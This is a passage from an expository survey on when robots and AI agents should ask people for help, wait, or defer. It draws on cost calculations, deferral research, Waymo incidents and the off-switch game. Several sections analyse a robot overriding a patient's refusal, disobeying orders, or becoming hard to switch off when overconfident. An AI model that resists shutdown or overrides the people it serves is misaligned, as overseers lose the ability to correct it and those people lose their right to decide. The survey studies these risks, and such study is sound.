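Robots appear mainly as characters in these tests. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to write alternative decisions. In one question, an AI that makes paperclips could turn all human resources into paperclips. People approved of two of the possible answers, stopping to ask its creators for clarification and finding a method that harms nobody. Models judged whether each supplied answer was acceptable, and matched people's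 judgements 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% with a list of rules in the prompt. With prompts designed to mislead the model, the rate without the rules dropped to 23.3%.

These scores show that models can usually recognise an acceptable option. The test is fairly easy in places. For example, in a question based on *The Terminator*, people approved of six of the seven answers and rejected only the nuclear launch. None of the tests in this section required a real or simulated robot to act in a moral conflict, and evidence of that kind is hard to find.

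### From proposing to doing

Choi and colleagues also asked models to write compromises and reframed options, and evaluators generally preferred these to the ones people had written. GPT-5's reframed options won 67.7% of their comparisons overall, against 23.7% for people's. When evaluators compared only feasibility, the two were nearly tied, at 43.8% and 43.0%. Nobody tried to carry out any of the options. The prompt also asked for an alternative, so the result shows only that models can write one on request.

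A text-only test can overstate how often a model would resolve conflicts in practice. Suppose a model proposes a third option in 80% of conflicts, half of its proposals would work, and it acts on three-quarters of the workable ones when it controls a robot. It would then resolve 30% of conflicts, although the text-only test would score it at 80%. These figures are invented, but a researcher could measure the real ones by running the same scenarios both as written questions and in a simulator.

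A written proposal may also avoid the question. Participants in Lindner and colleagues' study mostly liked creative answers, so an answer's popularity doesn't show whether it is evasive. Choi and colleagues guarded against evasion by rejecting vague promises to balance both sides and requiring a specific action. Models that wrote compromises also had to state a rule for making the trade-off. For the care robot, "respect both the patient and the rules" would fail the requirement for a specific action, while "move the patient now and call another nurse" would pass if the robot can do both.

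Even a specific proposal, such as calling another nurse, can be a way to avoid choosing, because the nurse may not answer. To deal with this, a tester can first ask an open question about what the robot should do, then tell the model that the robot tried its proposal and failed, and ask which of the two original options the robot should take. The first answer shows whether the model looks for a third option, and the second shows its fallback.

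## When is it worth asking a person, and how long should the robot wait?

A robot that calls a nurse spends time on the call, interrupts the nurse, and may get no reply. Whether the call is worthwhile depends on how much a reply could improve what the robot does next. The value of asking, V, is the expected saving from an answer, less the costs of delay, interruption and possible silence:

V = C₀ − [p × C(answer) + (1 − p) × C(silence)] − i

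C₀ is the expected cost of the best action the robot can take without asking, and p is the chance of an answer before it stops waiting. C(answer) and C(silence) are the expected total costs, including the wait, if the person does or doesn't reply. The cost of interrupting the person is i. The robot should ask if V is positive.

### What an answer is worth to the care robot

Scheutz and Malle stipulate that their care robot's painkiller is harmless. Suppose instead that the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is unsafe for this patient, that the supervisor would know whether it is, and that a nurse will come in 60 minutes. In invented units of harm, each minute of pain counts as 1, an unsafe dose as 200, and giving medicine without permission as 5.

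- If the robot gives the drug at once, the expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25.
- If it withholds the drug until the nurse comes, the cost is 60.
- If it asks and gets an answer after 5 minutes, the patient has 5 minutes of pain. There is a 90% chance that the supervisor agrees and the pain ends, and a 10% chance that the patient must wait the other 55 minutes. The expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10.5.

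If no answer comes, the robot's best option is to give the drug, so that is its fallback. If it first waits 20 minutes without an answer, the total loss is 45. Ignoring the burden of interrupting someone, asking beats giving the drug at once only if 10.5p + 45(1 − p) is below 25, which means p, the probability of an answer, must exceed about 58%. With a 5-minute limit, the loss without an answer is only 30, and p must exceed about 26%. The longer limit is worse because in this example any answer comes within five minutes, so the other fifteen minutes achieve nothing.

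If p is 80% and the limit is 5 minutes, asking leads to an average loss of 14.4. The robot should call unless interrupting the supervisor adds a loss of more than 10.6, which it might if she is in the middle of an operation.

If the drug is certainly harmless, giving it at once carries a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule. Waiting five minutes for permission also carries a penalty of 5, for the pain, so asking gains nothing even if the supervisor always answers. Permission looks like a formality in the original story because the robot already knows everything the supervisor could tell it.

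If the chance that the drug is unsafe is above 27.5%, the expected harm of giving it exceeds 60, so the robot's fallback should be to withhold it. Waiting for an answer then adds no pain, because the patient would be in pain anyway, so the robot can keep calling without a time limit until the nurse arrives.

### When to stop waiting

Real replies come at unpredictable times. Suppose the supervisor takes five minutes on average to answer when the phone line works, and is equally likely to answer in any minute. If the line is down, she never answers, and the robot can't tell whether the line works. The table shows the expected cost for different time limits, with the other values unchanged.

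| Time limit | 80% chance that the line works | 50% chance that the line works |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug at once | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 minutes | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 12 minutes | 16.9 | 24.5 |
| 20 minutes | 17.6 | 27.9 |

Every minute of silence makes it more likely that the line is down. After 12 silent minutes, an initial 80% chance that the line works falls to about 27%. With these values, waiting another minute is worthwhile only while that chance is above roughly 25%, so the robot should give up after about 12 minutes if it started at 80%, and after about 5 if it started at 50%. Stopping a few minutes early or late makes little difference, but a robot that waits for 20 minutes on a doubtful line does worse than one that never calls.

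Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a general theory of this kind of waiting after their own system failed. In 2000, about ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California each had a software agent called Friday that did chores such as rescheduling meetings when its user was late. At first, Friday learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while other people sat in meeting rooms. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

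The researchers concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Under the strategy H(5)A, for example, the human has up to five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include D, an action that changes the arrangements to buy time, such as postponing a meeting. Their agents hand over the decision itself, but the timing works the same way when a robot asks only for a fact or permission.

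Their model has four inputs: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to respond by a given time, how the cost of waiting grows, and what a D action costs and gains. For H followed by A, with control returning to the agent at time T, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [Q_A − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of a response at time t, Q_H and Q_A measure the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the cost of waiting. The first term covers the case where the human replies in time, and the second covers the case where they don't. The calculation for the painkiller has the same form but uses costs instead of utilities.

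Scerri and colleagues derive from the model that an agent should take a decision back from a person once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would be better than the agent's own. If the cost of waiting grows steadily and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, the agent faces the same choice every minute, so if waiting was right at first, it remains right. In the painkiller example, the robot gives up only because the lack of a reply is evidence about the state of the line.

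Their estimates show how much a strategy's final step can matter. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected utility was 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked the user and then decided, and −277 if it left the decision with the user indefinitely. The last figure is so low because the penalty for waiting rises exponentially in their model.

The care robot's counterpart to their D action is offering to help the patient into a more comfortable position. Suppose this halves the pain for 20 minutes. The robot can then wait 20 minutes for an answer, and asking beats giving the drug at once if p is above 36%, compared with 58% before. A third option that doesn't solve the problem can still be useful if it makes waiting less harmful. Scerri and colleagues found that buying time helps most when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high. If it is very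 low, the person probably won't answer in the extra time either, and if it is very high, the extra time is hardly needed.

The group used a version of Friday that planned in this way for about seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the earlier serious mistakes, though it sometimes passed a decision to its user a few minutes sooner than necessary. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers were among the users and the mistakes involved meetings rather than medical care. Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, so that their agent would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

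### Does an unreachable supervisor cancel the rule?

If the supervisor never answers, the care robot in the example above gives the drug and takes a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule. Scheutz and Malle's argument from "ought implies can" would remove that penalty by dropping the ban on giving medicine without permission. But the robot can still obey the ban by withholding the drug, and Scheutz and Malle's own formalisation includes a separate rule that the robot must not give the medicine if it lacks permission. When the phone line is broken, the robot lacks permission, so the ban applies.

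The robot cannot both obey the ban and give the drug to relieve the pain. "Ought implies can" therefore implies that the two duties can't both stand, but not which one should go. It would equally well support dropping the duty to relieve pain. To choose between them, the robot needs some ranking or weights, like the costs in the example.

It matters whether the robot treats the ban as outweighed or cancelled. A robot that treats it as outweighed still counts the breach against giving the drug, and withholds the drug if the danger is great enough. If the robot treats the ban as cancelled, nothing checks its own estimate of the danger. Cancelling the ban also gives people a reason to disconnect the robot. A patient dependent on painkillers could unplug the router and ask again.

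Scheutz and Malle's conclusion would follow from a different rule, such as "consult the supervisor if you can reach her, and otherwise use your judgement". Some employers might prefer that rule for mild painkillers and the strict one for morphine. The people responsible for the robot should make this choice in advance, so that the robot doesn't make it for them by inferring the looser rule from the stricter one. They should also write down what the robot should do if the supervisor doesn't answer, for example that it may give one standard dose after 12 minutes of calling and must report it.

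Scerri and colleagues let users forbid an agent to take certain actions in certain situations. If the users' rules together forbid every action in some state, the planner treats that state as forbidden too and works backwards to avoid reaching it, the same method that keeps a robot out of inevitable collisions. A care robot that planned this way would keep the ban when the line failed. It would try to avoid being alone with a patient in pain and without permission to give medicine, for instance by asking about the night's medicine before the supervisor goes off duty. But it can't always avoid such a state, so its designers still have to say what it should do there.

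### Asking when the planner is unsure

The value of asking requires probabilities and costs that most robots don't have. Many robot planners therefore ask when they are uncertain which action is right. An influential example is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
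2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The researchers collect example scenarios, 400 in most of their tests, and label the correct step in each. They record the probability the model gave the correct step, then set the threshold low enough for that step to pass in the desired share of cases, such as 85%. If new scenarios resemble the examples, the correct step will pass about as often.

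If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, its model might give the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. With a threshold of 0.2, both scores are high enough, so the robot asks. When KnowNo sorted toy food on a table by a simulated person's tastes, 76% of its plans were correct, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked. However, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task with a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its target, but it needed help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

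The guarantee assumes that the person answers and answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. KnowNo therefore has no equivalent of p and no time limit. It also ignores how serious each mistake would be. If the care robot is 90% sure that the drug is safe, a threshold of 0.2 leaves only one option, and the robot gives the drug without asking. At the costs above, an answer would have saved 14.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that decisions with different failure costs need separate calibration, which would help with this problem. An average guarantee can also hide rare failures. If one task in a hundred involves a forced violation, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still succeed in 85% of its tasks.

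Much of the later work tries to make robots ask less. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that robots ask too often when the model's probabilities are poor, because too many options pass the threshold. It improves the probabilities by separating what the person wants from what the robot can do, which reduces requests for help while the correct option still nearly always passes. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures, because a small uncertainty early in a task can affect everything that follows. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the same kind of model's uncertainty about each small piece of its output, and finds that a program trained on how this uncertainty changes over time is better at deciding when to ask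 than conformal prediction.

All these systems respond to uncertainty about which action is correct. A robot forced to break a norm may have no such uncertainty, because it can know exactly what each action does and which norm it breaks. It then needs permission or a new fact, but a confidence threshold will not prompt it to ask for either.

### Questions that can change the plan

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) comes closer to showing when a question is worth asking, because it penalizes the robot for each one. The robot has to pick up medicine and deliver it to an injured person, but doesn't know whether it can get past the fire, smoke, net and yellow box in the area. It never asks about the box, because none of its best routes goes near it. The fire and the net affect the choice of route equally, but the robot considers the fire much more likely to be an obstacle. It therefore asks about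 the fire and the smoke first, and usually won't need to ask about the net.

The care robot can apply the same test. Asking the supervisor whether the patient is in pain would be pointless if the robot would act the same way whatever the answer. Asking whether the patient takes a drug that reacts badly with the painkiller is useful, because a "yes" would change the plan. The patient might know this even if the supervisor doesn't pick up.

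Robots can also learn how likely a particular person is to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) shares household tasks with a person and keeps an estimate of p. In one session the person refused twice in a row, and the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. So an explanation can raise p with little effort. A robot that stops asking after two refusals would not find out that its estimate was wrong.

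Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also consider how useful the help is likely to be. A robot exploring a tunnel might follow a simple rule, such as calling its operator whenever it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. Their robot instead learned from recordings of 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much after help, which depends partly on the operator's skill. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, it explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot following the simple rule. Novice operators benefited, and experts did no worse.

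During training, the robot gets a reward if it is stuck, calls for help and gets no answer, because the call was justified. That makes sense in a tunnel, where a stuck robot loses little by waiting. For a robot whose fallback gets worse the longer it waits, the same reward would teach it to ignore the harm from waiting without an answer.

### Asking once and remembering the answer

A robot that meets the same conflict every week could save time by remembering how people settled it. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) proposes a system that does this for ordinary choices, such as whether to run a washing machine when the power grid is strained and extra demand could mean burning coal. The system learns how well each action serves each value, as a share of the best possible score, and the user sets a minimum for each value. With minimums of 80% for comfort and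 75% for ecology, an action that scores 85% and 80% is acceptable. The system reports a dilemma when no action meets every minimum, so the same situation can be a dilemma for one user and not for another.

Tassella and colleagues describe three ways a system could find out what its user would do in a dilemma. It can ask each time, which is easy to build but leaves all the work to the user. It can ask in advance for general preferences, such as a ranking of values, though people may struggle to state these and may want different things in different situations. Or it can infer preferences from the user's everyday behaviour, which takes the least effort from the user but requires intrusive monitoring and may not yet be feasible. They have not tested these proposals on users.

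A stored answer would spare the care robot's patient the five-minute wait, but it would miss anything that had changed since, such as a new prescription. The patient is also well placed to decide how to weigh pain against risk, but not whether two drugs interact. Letting users set the minimums is risky too, because a user who sets them all to zero will never face a dilemma. Tassella and colleagues note that society may find some settings unacceptable, and a hospital would presumably set the safety minimums itself.

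### What a question implies

A question can also do harm by what it suggests. If someone tells a robot to punch a student and the robot asks which one, it seems willing to punch one of them. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain that people expect questions to be relevant. Asking "which one?" makes little sense if the robot will refuse either way. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people who watched such exchanges were more inclined to think the robot would approve of the act and to regard the act itself as permissible. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, point out that these exchanges may affect bystanders as well as the person who gave the order.

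The problem arises because most robots resolve ambiguous words before they do any moral reasoning. Jackson and Williams reverse the order:

1. The robot lists everything the speaker might mean.
2. It simulates each possibility and checks whether it can do it without a forbidden action or a forbidden state.
3. If several possibilities pass, it asks about those only.
4. If one passes, it states that it assumes this is what the speaker meant, and does it.
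5. If none passes, it explains what is wrong with each.

A person tells the robot to fetch "the vase" when there are two, one of which is off limits because it is fragile. The robot says it will assume the person means the plastic one, and fetches it.

To test this, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, an office worker alone with a robot tells it to steal the cash box, but there are two. In one video the robot asks which box. In the other it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. Jackson and Williams predicted that people who saw the refusal would be less likely to think the robot approved of the theft. The data fit this prediction about 12,900 times better than they fit no difference, a ratio called a Bayes factor. For the prediction that these viewers would themselves consider the theft less permissible, the factor was 18.7, which is still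 strong evidence. Every viewer saw either the question or the refusal, so the experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal reinforced it. Jackson and Williams allow for both.

When every possibility breaks a norm, the robot in their method explains why and waits. The care robot also needs to ask whether someone could authorise an exception, which their method doesn't include. Asking the supervisor for permission should be less risky than asking which box to steal, since it implies that the robot won't act without her agreement. The robot should still state the rule before asking, for example, "I may not give this drug without your permission, and the patient is in severe pain. May I give one dose?" Asking the patient "Should I give the drug anyway?" suggests that the rule is negotiable, and the patient can't lift it.

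### When every robot asks at once

The calculations so far treat each request separately, but many vehicles can need help at the same time, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at its worst, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), which describes videos of driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

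The taxis belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told cars to pull over and park. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals.

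Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and reports that they worked well in smaller outages. An invented example shows how they could cause long waits in a larger one. Suppose 20 people each handle a request in 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. There are 800 cars, and each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes. If the cars ask at 5% of signals, the staff get 20 requests a minute and keep up easily, so each car waits about half a minute. If the cars ask at 15%, they send 60 requests a minute at first and a queue forms. It grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. By then about 267 cars, a third of the fleet, are waiting, each for nearly seven minutes.

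Each car in this example might have judged correctly, based on response times on a normal day, that a half-minute check was worthwhile. But each car that joins the queue makes those behind it wait longer. A robot that shares its human helpers with others should consider that delay when deciding whether to ask, and should update its estimate of the waiting time as the queue grows.

The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School observed that some of the stopped taxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent.

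Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, and they would have little to do on other days. Waymo chose to send its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This information can replace thousands of separate questions about junctions because they all have the same answer. The approach would work less well for a hundred care robots with different patients, although a supervisor could still approve one rule for all patients with no known drug interactions.

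The company's account does not include how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to coping. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the phone network as well as the traffic lights. Care robots would then lose contact with their supervisors just as more patients were hurt, so their designers can't assume that a robot is as likely to get an answer when it badly needs one as at other times.

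## When should a person decide instead of the robot?

Suppose the care robot's supervisor answers the phone. The robot can ask her whether the painkiller is safe and then make the choice itself, or it can defer to her and do as she says. One reason to defer to someone is that they may judge better than the robot. A separate reason is that they may have the right to decide.

Often both reasons apply to the same person, because employers tend to give authority to people who know the work. But suppose the patient is fully alert and refuses the painkiller, although he is in severe pain and the drug is harmless. The supervisor knows more about medicine than he does, and perhaps the robot does too. He still has the right to refuse, so the robot should not give him the drug. The supervisor can permit the dose, which the patient cannot do, but she can't force him to take it. The robot therefore needs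 both of them to agree.

The distinction matters more as robots improve. If the robot defers only because the supervisor is better at spotting dangerous drug interactions, it has no reason to defer once it surpasses her. But the patient's right to refuse stays the same however much the robot learns. *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes a similar split in people's attitudes. They often rate moral advice from language models as more balanced or empathetic than human advice, yet remain reluctant to give machines moral authority.

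### Deferring to the better judge

When the reason for deferring is better judgement, the robot can follow a simple rule. It should defer a case when

person's expected error + cost of involving them < robot's expected error.

The rule grew out of rejection learning, which dates from the 1950s and studies programs that may decline to classify a case. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, so the program answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, or 90% if c is 0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on what happens to the case after a refusal.

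In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that whoever decides the cases a program rejects may decide them badly. They imagined a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a non-pigmented kind. Under rejection learning, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its doubts. They called their approach learning to defer, and proved that rejection learning is a special case of it, where the person's expected error is the same for every input.

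In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. They also allow for the burden of consulting the person. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being wrong and a doctor has a 12% chance. If interrupting the doctor is as bad as a 5% chance of an error, the program should defer, because 12% plus 5% is less than 20%. If it is as bad as a 10% chance, the total is 22%, so the program should decide for itself.

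Mozannar and Sontag also argue that the program should learn its task and its deferral rule together. Suppose a simple program can't learn to read both common and rare scans well, and a doctor reads the common ones perfectly. The program should then concentrate on the rare scans and leave the common ones to the doctor. If it first learned to read scans without taking the doctor into account, it would try to learn both kinds and might read neither well.

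Their method needs a record of the expert's past decisions and the correct answers. A care robot could collect such a record for drug interactions, but forced violations are probably too rare and too varied to provide many examples.

### When the person's reliability changes

A person's expected error can change within a few hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If a program correctly cleared 77% at any hour and was otherwise as good as the radiologists, it should defer to them in the early morning and decide for itself in the late morning.

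Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how often it defers. It can track only the answers to cases it passes to the expert, and only if someone later checks them. It was more accurate than standard methods at classifying images, diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although the accuracy of some followed that of real people over time.

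The downside of involving a person also changes with the number of cases already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this for experts with limited capacity, where each deferred case joins a queue. The driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut needed a deferral rule that took the length of the queue into account.

Deferring can also make the person less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the program handled 90% of all cases itself, it passed on 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. People who saw a very lopsided mix were less accurate on the class they saw most often, whichever class that was.

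Pesenti and colleagues' tentative explanation is that people expect a more even mix of answers and begin to doubt a long run of identical ones. If so, a supervisor who receives only requests that deserve a yes may start to refuse some of them. Telling her in advance that most requests will be sound might help.

### What counts as an error in a moral choice?

The rule counts errors, so it needs correct answers to compare decisions with. Of the tasks in these experiments, detecting hate speech comes closest to a moral judgement. In the dataset that Pesenti and colleagues used, three annotators labelled each message and the majority's label is treated as correct, so an expert who disagrees with the majority is counted as making an error. LaCroix's objection to moral benchmarks also applies here.

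People disagree even more about dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, three annotators judged the same 100 dilemmas, and any two of them chose the same action in roughly two-thirds of cases. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable and 0.92 on what would benefit the person in the dilemma. If a robot deferred to one of these annotators and an engineer graded the decisions against another's choices, about a third would be marked wrong, however carefully the first annotator had decided. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares moral judgements by people and language models, treats the majority's answer as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

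Choosing better judges is also difficult. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about when a robot may deceive someone for their own good, for example while teaching an older adult to sort pills. Ordinary people may approve of a common wrong, such as speeding, while experts disagree deeply and there is no reliable way to identify them. The paper counted philosophy professors who teach ethics as experts, which it acknowledges is imperfect. It suggests relying on answers that both groups share. Where there is no consensus and little is at stake, the robot could do something that at least some people consider reasonable.

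In a moral conflict, better judgement is therefore often a weak reason for deferring, and authority matters more. A forced violation usually raises both factual questions and questions of priority. Whether the painkiller is dangerous is a factual question, so the robot should ask whoever is most likely to know. If a hospital robot can deliver only one of two urgent packages on time, which ward should wait is a question of priority. The ward manager should decide because the hospital has given her that job, even if nobody can show that she makes fewer moral errors than the robot.

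### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person would choose to defer to them, even if it could act alone. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person. It can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

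Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defers to someone who errs with probability e | 6 − 14e |

A perfect judge allows the good action and blocks the bad one. A person who errs with probability e sometimes blocks the good action, which loses 6e on average, and sometimes allows the bad one, which loses another 8e. Deferring to that person is then better than switching off only if e is below 6/14, or about 0.43.

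Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly. It does better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's choice gives it information it lacks. The proof assumes that waiting does no harm, so the result would change if a patient were in pain during the delay.

Whether the robot defers also depends on its confidence. If it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less than about 10% of the time. If it is certain, it defers only to someone who is never wrong, so an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

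My example assumes that people err equally often in both directions, but in the paper's own model of human error, they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone might wrongly block the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the −20 action only 12% of the time. Deferring to that person is worth about 3.4, compared with 2.2 if both error rates were 27%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not.

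Later work adds conditions to the case for deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even this uncertainty may not be enough, because an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

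In the game, the robot treats a refusal as evidence that the action is bad for the person. This partly respects a patient who turns down a painkiller, because his own preferences determine what the drug is worth to him. But the robot still weighs his refusal by how reliable it thinks he is. If it is 95% sure that the drug is good for him and thinks he is wrong one time in five, it expects 7.4 from deferring and 8.5 from acting, so it gives him the drug anyway. A designer who wants the robot to respect his right to refuse should remove "give the drug anyway" from its options, whatever the expected values.

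### Should the robot always obey?

A robot that defers to an order follows it, but people sometimes give orders they would not want carried out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that works out the person's preferences from their orders so far and acts on those. They prove that if the person is not perfectly rational, the best robot of the second kind does better on average. For example, if a patient asks for tea with milk on thirty afternoons and once, half asleep, asks for tea with salt, the robot that always obeys brings tea with salt.

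The second robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything. It eventually gains more when the person is less rational, but it also learns more slowly because the person's orders are less informative.

The proof assumes the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of the things that mattered to the person out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant considerations to the model, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

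Suppose the care robot's model includes pain and the risk of side effects but not alertness. The patient refuses a painkiller because it makes him drowsy and his daughter is about to visit. Nothing in the robot's model explains the refusal, so the robot is likely to treat it as a mistake. A robot can therefore override someone because its model lacks a consideration, just as it can report a forced violation because its model lacks an action.

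Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys, for example, the first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to take the ordered action. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A robot with this check did better than one without it when the model had gaps, and just as well when there were none. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

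Their results concern how much the robot benefits the person, so they are a better reason to ignore a slip of the tongue about tea than to override a deliberate refusal of medicine.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Even when a person is available, handing them the decision can replace a correct choice with a wrong one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case in its preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came up to a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and the car was the first vehicle to do so.

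The car then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The car had asked only for a fact and still had to decide whether to pass, but the answer in effect made that decision.

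A car can guard against this by treating an answer as evidence. Suppose it is 95% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

That is far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce it to under 1%, unless both assistants were wrong for the same reason, such as a blurred camera image.

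The incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, Austin school officials have counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses. The publication also reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about driverless-car companies' use of remote assistants. The NTSB has described an assistant's wrong answer in only one case, so it is unclear how often assistants make such mistakes.

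### What a handover needs

For a handover to work, the person needs enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it and the authority to decide.

A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres each second. If a driver who has been reading needs eight seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, the car has to request the handover about 290 metres before it reaches the danger. A handover would therefore come too late for a danger that appears 150 metres ahead, but the car could stop by itself within about 111 metres, given the reaction time and brakes in the earlier driving example. Waymo's cars are designed so that no driver has to be ready to take over, and the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails.

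When a robot and a person each know something the other doesn't, handing over the decision without sharing that information can be worse than not handing it over. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code that deletes a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

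| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

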